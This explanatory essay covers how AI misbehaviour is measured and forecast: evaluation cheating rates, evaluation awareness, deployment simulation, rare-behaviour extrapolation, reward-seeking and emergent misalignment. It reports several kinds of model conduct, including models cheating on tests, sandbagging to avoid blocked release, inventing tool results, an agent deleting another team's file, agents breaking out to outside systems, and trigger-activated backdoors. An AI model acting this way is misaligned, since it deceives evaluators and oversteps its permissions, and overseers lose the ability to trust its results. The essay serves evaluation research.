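The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined attempted to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 attempted it in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%), while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. With about 475 runs per model, chance could easily explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, but it less easily explains the gap between each of them and Mythos Preview, especially for GPT-5.4.

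Undetected cheating inflates a capability score. Suppose the assistant scored 80% over 500 attempts, but cheated in 40 of them (8%) and passed each time. Without cheating, it would have scored between 72% and 80%, depending on how many of those 40 problems it could have solved properly.

A tester who notices cheating still has to decide how to count it, and METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely because of this choice. METR got its lowest estimate by counting cheating as failure, which is too harsh if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. It got its highest by counting cheating as success, which credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

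The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures cheating as a behaviour in its own right, reporting the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

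| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. Small differences are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and repeats are not independent evidence about new situations. An average of 8% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a firm whose work resembled those two scenarios would see a much higher rate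 than the one in the table.

The definition also affects the rate. Gray Swan includes cases in which an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with AISI's because the two organisations used different definitions and tested different models.

A model's cheating rate can also change when it sees other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. A rate measured on single agents could therefore be much too low for a team of them.

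Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read the records. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. METR also warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

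### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias a measurement of propensity, because a system may behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 5% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. The measured rate will be 4.2% if it recognises a fifth of the test cases and 1.8% if it recognises four fifths, even though its behaviour in real use is the same.

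Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). During one stretch of reinforcement learning that included no tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of cases in which the o3 model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which suggests that this form of awareness is mainly a problem for measuring behaviour.

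The bias can also make a model look worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a model can recognise a test but guess wrongly what it rewards, for example by concluding that it should obey a harmful instruction. In several of their tests, the rate of misconduct stayed high even though the model often reasoned about how it would be graded.

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability, makes a capability score too low. In one of the o3 tests, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release. A version from late in its capability training sandbagged in 1.7% of cases, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Ordinary benchmarks contain no such warning, so 10.8% is not an estimate of how often the model sandbags on them. But a high score on a test for dangerous abilities would often prevent a model's release, and a model that knows how developers use such tests might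 sandbag without the warning. Reasoning about being in a test also increased during training when a high score would prevent release, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would.

A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so how often it mentions being tested is only a partial measure of its awareness. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, reasoning about the grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between late capability training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its reasons. The same doubt applies to later models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, in tests by the safety group Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did.

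Testers can look for these effects by changing the apparent stakes and comparing the results. They can also make the test harder to distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real conversations.

### Questions to ask about a published score

The firm could put these questions to the vendor about its 80%:

- What did the assistant actually do, and what claim does that support? Repairing open-source Python code is some evidence about repairing a payment program, but not direct evidence.
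- How many unrelated problems were there, and what is the margin of error? For a comparison, on how many problems did the two assistants get different results?
- When did the problems and their answers become public, and did anyone read through the failures to see whether the grading was fair?
- Which tools, settings and number of attempts produced the score, and will a customer get the same ones at the price on offer?
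- How did the testers look for cheating, and how did they count it?
- Could the assistant tell that it was in a test, and did it have any reason to score high or low?
- Who ran the test, and could the developer have blocked the result? OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR states that it changed none of its conclusions.

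## Can the rate of unwanted behaviour be estimated before release?

A vendor could answer all of those questions well and still not know how often its coding assistant will misbehave in daily use, for example by rewriting a test that its program can't pass. Developers can now estimate the rates of fairly common faults before release by replaying old conversations with the new model. In the best-documented trial, most estimates were within a factor of two of the actual rate. For rare faults, developers rely on extrapolation or theories of training, which have been tested less.

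### What hard prompts leave out

Developers usually test for misconduct with prompts that are likely to provoke it. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, for example, consists of real users' prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. This is an efficient way to find out whether a model has a fault, since ordinary requests may offer few occasions for it. But the share of bad replies to such prompts is not the rate in use, which also depends on how common each kind of request is:

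rate in use = Σ (share of requests of kind k) × (failure rate on kind k)

A test made of hard prompts estimates how often a system fails on a few kinds of request, but not what share of real requests each kind makes up. Suppose an assistant fails on 20% of hard requests. If one request in 10,000 is hard, this causes 2 failures per 100,000 requests. If one in 100 is hard, it causes 200. The test also misses failures on easy requests, which may outnumber failures on hard ones because easy requests are so common.

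Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often models gave disallowed replies to hard prompts and in real conversations. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real conversations, disallowed replies about sexual content were more common, at 110.2 per 100,000, compared with 13.7 about violence. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 gave a disallowed reply to the hard prompts about extremism, so the test did not indicate that the real rate would rise from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1.

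### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method it calls deployment simulation. Suppose the company wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. It proceeds as follows:

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
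3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misconduct, OpenAI fixes a grader, which is a model with written instructions for recognising it. If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. OpenAI then freezes the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compares the two sets of rates.

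Because OpenAI uses the same graders both times, a change in the rate can't come from a change in the marking. But a grader's mistakes can affect both figures in the same way, so a good match shows that OpenAI can predict how often its graders will flag misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, 11 of which concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming that unfinished work was complete, and mentioning in the written reasoning that a conversation might be a test. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed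 OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

### How good were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. The hard-prompt test covered nine categories across the three releases, which gives 27 comparisons. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

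This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the test found no bad replies before or after and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10. OpenAI also could not have known beforehand which rates would change a lot. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, while guessing would have been right about 7 times.

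The forecasts of the rates themselves look better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives their median error as a factor of 1.5. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts, but some faults are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

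Six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the quality varied. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
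| Stating facts the model knows it made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive, because the rate had tripled and a forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong. Overall, though, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than "no change" (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues had chosen the scoring rule in advance, and it penalises a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual count. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

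The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore seems to help when a new model behaves differently from the old one, and to add noise when it doesn't. A developer doesn't know in advance which case applies. A large predicted change is a reason to investigate before release, but it may be an artefact of the simulation.

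Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The team then found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. When the simulation was compared with "no change", the p-value was 0.64 in the first version, 0.20 in the second and 0.66 after the corrections. When it was compared with estimates based on hard prompts, the p-values were 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047. A value of 0.047 would normally count as significant, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

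### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Such an error could arise because people asked GPT-5.4 different things, or because the simulated surroundings differed from the real ones. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This kept the model and the requests the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the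 software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own. They have since changed it, but only a new round of forecasts can show whether that was enough.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it. The researchers later simulated that release, and the audit found the behaviour. But this is a single retrospective case of a fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare one.

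### Agents, new users and outside testers

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used have often changed since. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

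A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%, so with all the help in place, that model could hardly tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones. These results show that the simulation is realistic for a model already in use, but they don't yet show that it can forecast how a new model will behave.

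Realism also makes the simulation harder for a model to recognise as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

The method assumes that people will keep making similar requests, but they may not if the new model can do more. It also simulates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a conversation would develop. Even without a new model, misconduct rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models at the time. Using the most recent conversations should reduce this source of error.

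Outsiders lack the private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is enough for a rough check on a developer's figures. A firm that has kept its old requests could get better estimates for its own use by replaying them with the assistant it is considering buying.

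### What a clean test shows

Suppose the firm replays its old jobs and the assistant never rewrites a test. The true rate may still be above zero. If the assistant misbehaves with probability p on each job, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n jobs is

(1 − p)^n.

The largest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

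p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why a success rate of up to 3% was still possible after 100 failed attempts in the earlier example. To support the forecast that the assistant will alter the tests in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, the firm would need to observe about 3,000 jobs that the assistant could not finish and find no altered tests in any of them.

The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the jobs are independent, so all 3,000 must be different.

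Williams and colleagues made a more cautious calculation for the GPT-5.4 audit. They assumed the audit would reliably detect a new kind of misconduct only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 2.9 replies per 100,000, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4.

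Even these small rates matter when a service has many users. If a test of a million replies finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that gives a billion replies a day. OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

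### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Some requests come closer to causing a failure than others, so a test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a request comes by its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth attempt. The researchers estimate this chance for each request by generating many replies or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

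They then look only at the riskiest requests. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n requests. The forecast assumes that

−ln p(n) = K × n^(−s),

where K and s are positive numbers fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century.

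Suppose that p(100) is 0.01% and p(1,000) is 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, which gives a predicted p(100,000) of 2%. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and found that even the worst caused harm in only 0.1% of attempts would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 will cause harm in about 2% of attempts.

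Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 requests, they predicted how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the smallest being 100 requests, 72% were that close. The average error on the logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than that. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, and its average error was equivalent to a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

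Most of these figures measure the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but is only a proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. They correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also had some success with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

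An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help decide whether a risk is remote or close, but it is too imprecise to state as a rate. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers learn from what fails. The researchers extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Extrapolating from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use would be a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the curve holds that far.

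### Predicting behaviour from how a model is trained

Replaying conversations and extrapolating from risky requests both require a finished model, or nearly one. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research says it has made evaluations its second priority because they can't be used to predict what the next generation of models will do. It now studies how training produces behaviour.

Training might produce reward-seeking, a tendency to act on what the grader in training seems to reward instead of what the developer wants. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two motives by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learns that graders reward finishing the task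 while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes graders reward, the model is to that extent a reward-seeker. The researchers instil these beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model may take such a statement for a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it in 40% of cases when it believed that graders reward finishing, and in 24% when it believed that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about graders therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.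 The effect also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seeking will increase in future models as developers use more reinforcement learning, but not by how much. Their main evidence is a single training run of a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking or the method doesn't always detect the increase, though one failure on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

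A theory of training might explain the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking. An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

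A model trained on ten kinds of task spends a tenth of its training on each, which may be enough to learn a separate way of doing each one well. If it trains on 10,000 kinds, it spends very little on each, but every task gives it practice at working out what the grader rewards.

Van der Weij and colleagues report that the framework held when they tested it on several models and training set-ups, which supports it as a description of how traits spread during training. To forecast incidents per 100,000 replies, a developer would also need to know how common the trait was at the start, what later safety training does to it, and how often users' requests bring it out. The prediction about variety is easier to test. A laboratory could train one copy of a model on ten kinds of task and another on 10,000, using the same computing power for each, then use the method of Højmark and colleagues to see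 which copy attends more to the grader.

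## Why are developers still surprised, and is some surprise unavoidable?

Developers can forecast how often a fault will occur only if somebody has thought to count it, and nobody was counting calculator hacking when it first appeared. In four better-known cases between 2020 and 2026, people also learned something important about a model late, sometimes after a warning. Some theorists argue that, even with careful study, nobody could foresee everything a sufficiently capable system will do.

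### GPT-3 and the million users

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on set tasks such as arithmetic. During training, the company found that the model could also speak Italian and write Python programs, which nobody had expected. After release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could build websites in JavaScript. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, as saying that you have to "deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what such a model can do. Amodei worried that a developer could make a model that is very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

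A simple calculation supports his remark. Suppose one request in 100,000 would reveal a certain ability. Testers who send 10,000 varied requests have about a 10% chance of finding it, while a million users who send one request each are almost certain to. Developers can now generate a million test requests by computer, so they depend less on the public than they did in 2020. But someone still has to know what to ask for. For example, researchers discovered long after GPT-3 was developed that models reason better when asked to write out their steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

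Amodei says the Python programming really surprised him. The only warning was that an earlier model could already translate, though he recalls in a16z's *Improving AI* that some people dismissed it as "a bot that translates really badly". Its translation suggested that predicting words could produce other abilities, but not which would come next.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

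OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

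None of these checks measured sycophancy. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it also relied on users' ratings and preferences, and a model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test.

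Before the update, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers also said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on a Thursday, the fault was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

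### Emergent misalignment

The next surprise came from an experiment first reported in February 2025 and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

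Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers chose the questions, so these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also caution that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

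Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. The researchers therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intention the training examples seem to imply. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, suggests that training changes the character the model plays, and that a generally malicious character is more likely, given the texts the model has learned from, than one who is malicious only when writing Python.

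Before publishing, the team tested whether experts could have foreseen this. They gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to a statement by Evans quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans has called it "a little survey", so it is only a rough guide to what the field expected. But it guards against hindsight, which matters because many people said after publication that the result was obvious. One commentator had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. In the paper's supplement, Betley and colleagues say they know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

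The team did have a hint from an earlier project, in which they asked models trained on insecure code whether the models were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves much lower scores than usual, and the team found the effect when they followed this up.

Other researchers can now partly predict emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four families of models, including the newer Qwen3.5, and alignment fell in all of them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), training on bad medical, financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers in 27% to 35% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would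 be afterwards.

The effect still surprises developers who know about it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could measure dangerous abilities. The models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies may hide the misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts, such as prompts that resemble code.

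### What a warning is worth

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing reached another company's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warning signs.

In this case and in that of GPT-4o, the company had some of the relevant information beforehand. But staff also raise concerns before releases that go well, and few people look back at those. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they will object to 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so an update they object to has a 24% chance of having a serious fault. A company that cancelled every such update would be wrong about three times out of four, and one that ignored the objections would release all 30 faulty updates. A better response is to run a further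 test aimed at the objection. For GPT-4o, that could have been a few hundred prompts designed to invite flattery, which would have taken very little effort.

In their work on predictable AI, Zhou and colleagues argue that liability for harm should depend on whether any diligent method could have predicted it, not on whether the designers did. By this standard, the flattery was probably foreseeable. Emergent misalignment probably wasn't foreseeable before 2025, but a firm that now trains a model on harmful examples has little excuse for not testing the model broadly.

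### Must a smarter system be unpredictable?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. His proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person.

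Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that there is at least one decision nobody could predict. People might still predict 99.9% of the system's decisions, including all the dangerous ones. The second step is also doubtful if the person can use tools. Someone with an exact copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy, without becoming any smarter.

The argument also doesn't explain the surprises of 2020 to 2025. GPT-4o's flattery involved no strategy that its developers couldn't understand, and they recognised it once they saw it. Even a system that is less capable than people overall can be unpredictable to them if it searches for solutions where they have difficulty looking, a point made in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes.

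Chess is the usual illustration of what people can still predict about a superior system. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Chess ratings turn this kind of prediction into a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

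E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%. As the gap grows, a spectator becomes worse at guessing the stronger player's moves and better at predicting the result.

This works because everyone knows a chess program's goal. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be helpful, but its training partly rewarded approval. Anyone who assumed the model would pursue the intended goal would have predicted the wrong result, and the error could have been worse with a more capable model. Yampolskiy acknowledges that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely.

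### What computability rules out

Yampolskiy also relies on limits from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "sell". A programmer could then write a program that uses the checker on its own code, prints "sell" if the answer is no, and stops without printing anything if the answer is yes. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

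The theorem applies to methods that must be right about every possible program. A checker can still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. A language model whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length is an easier case, since in principle a tester could run it on every input. In practice this would take far too long, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible inputs of ten tokens. An agent that works for days and stores its notes in outside files is closer to the theorem's general case.

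The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a related idea, computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Developers can partly get around this by running a model before they release it, but they can't run the real world it will meet, including its users, in advance.

Even an irreducible process may be predictable in outline. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small details. The lack of a shortcut to a system's details therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut to its overall pattern, though this doesn't prove that one exists for language models.

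### Rates and bounds

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. Amodei, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, called models "very unpredictable" and "inherently statistical systems". But a failure rate can be predictable even when single outputs are not, and developers can measure it over many requests without knowing how the model generates its words or how intelligent it is. The measurement is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests may not.

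Developers can also avoid predicting each step by limiting what the system is able to do. A coding assistant without permission to change the test files can't rewrite the tests, even if it tries. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, applies similar reasoning to AI far beyond human ability. He argues that people could still rule out some futures because the laws of physics don't allow them.

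Such a bound is only as reliable as our knowledge of the domain. Chemistry is well enough understood that even a very intelligent system should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is much less well understood, so such a system might find ways to influence people that nobody had imagined. Closing one route to an outcome may also leave others open. For example, an assistant that can't edit the tests might still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them.

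### Users who search for failures

A measured failure rate holds only while people keep making similar requests, and some users deliberately look for requests that make a model fail. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000, which is 1,000 failures a day. Then somebody posts a wording that causes the failure half the time, and 10,000 people a day try it. This adds 5,000 failures a day, so the rate rises sixfold although the model hasn't changed.

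*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who, after the GPT-4o update, pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT provided them. The user did not intend to misuse them. Such experiments can help a developer find a fault sooner, but an attacker can use the same method and keep the result secret.

An attacker who can influence a model's training can also make it misbehave only in response to a trigger that testers don't know. Betley and colleagues produced models that became misaligned only when a user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. The attacker could cause the behaviour at will, but testers may not find it in millions of ordinary requests.

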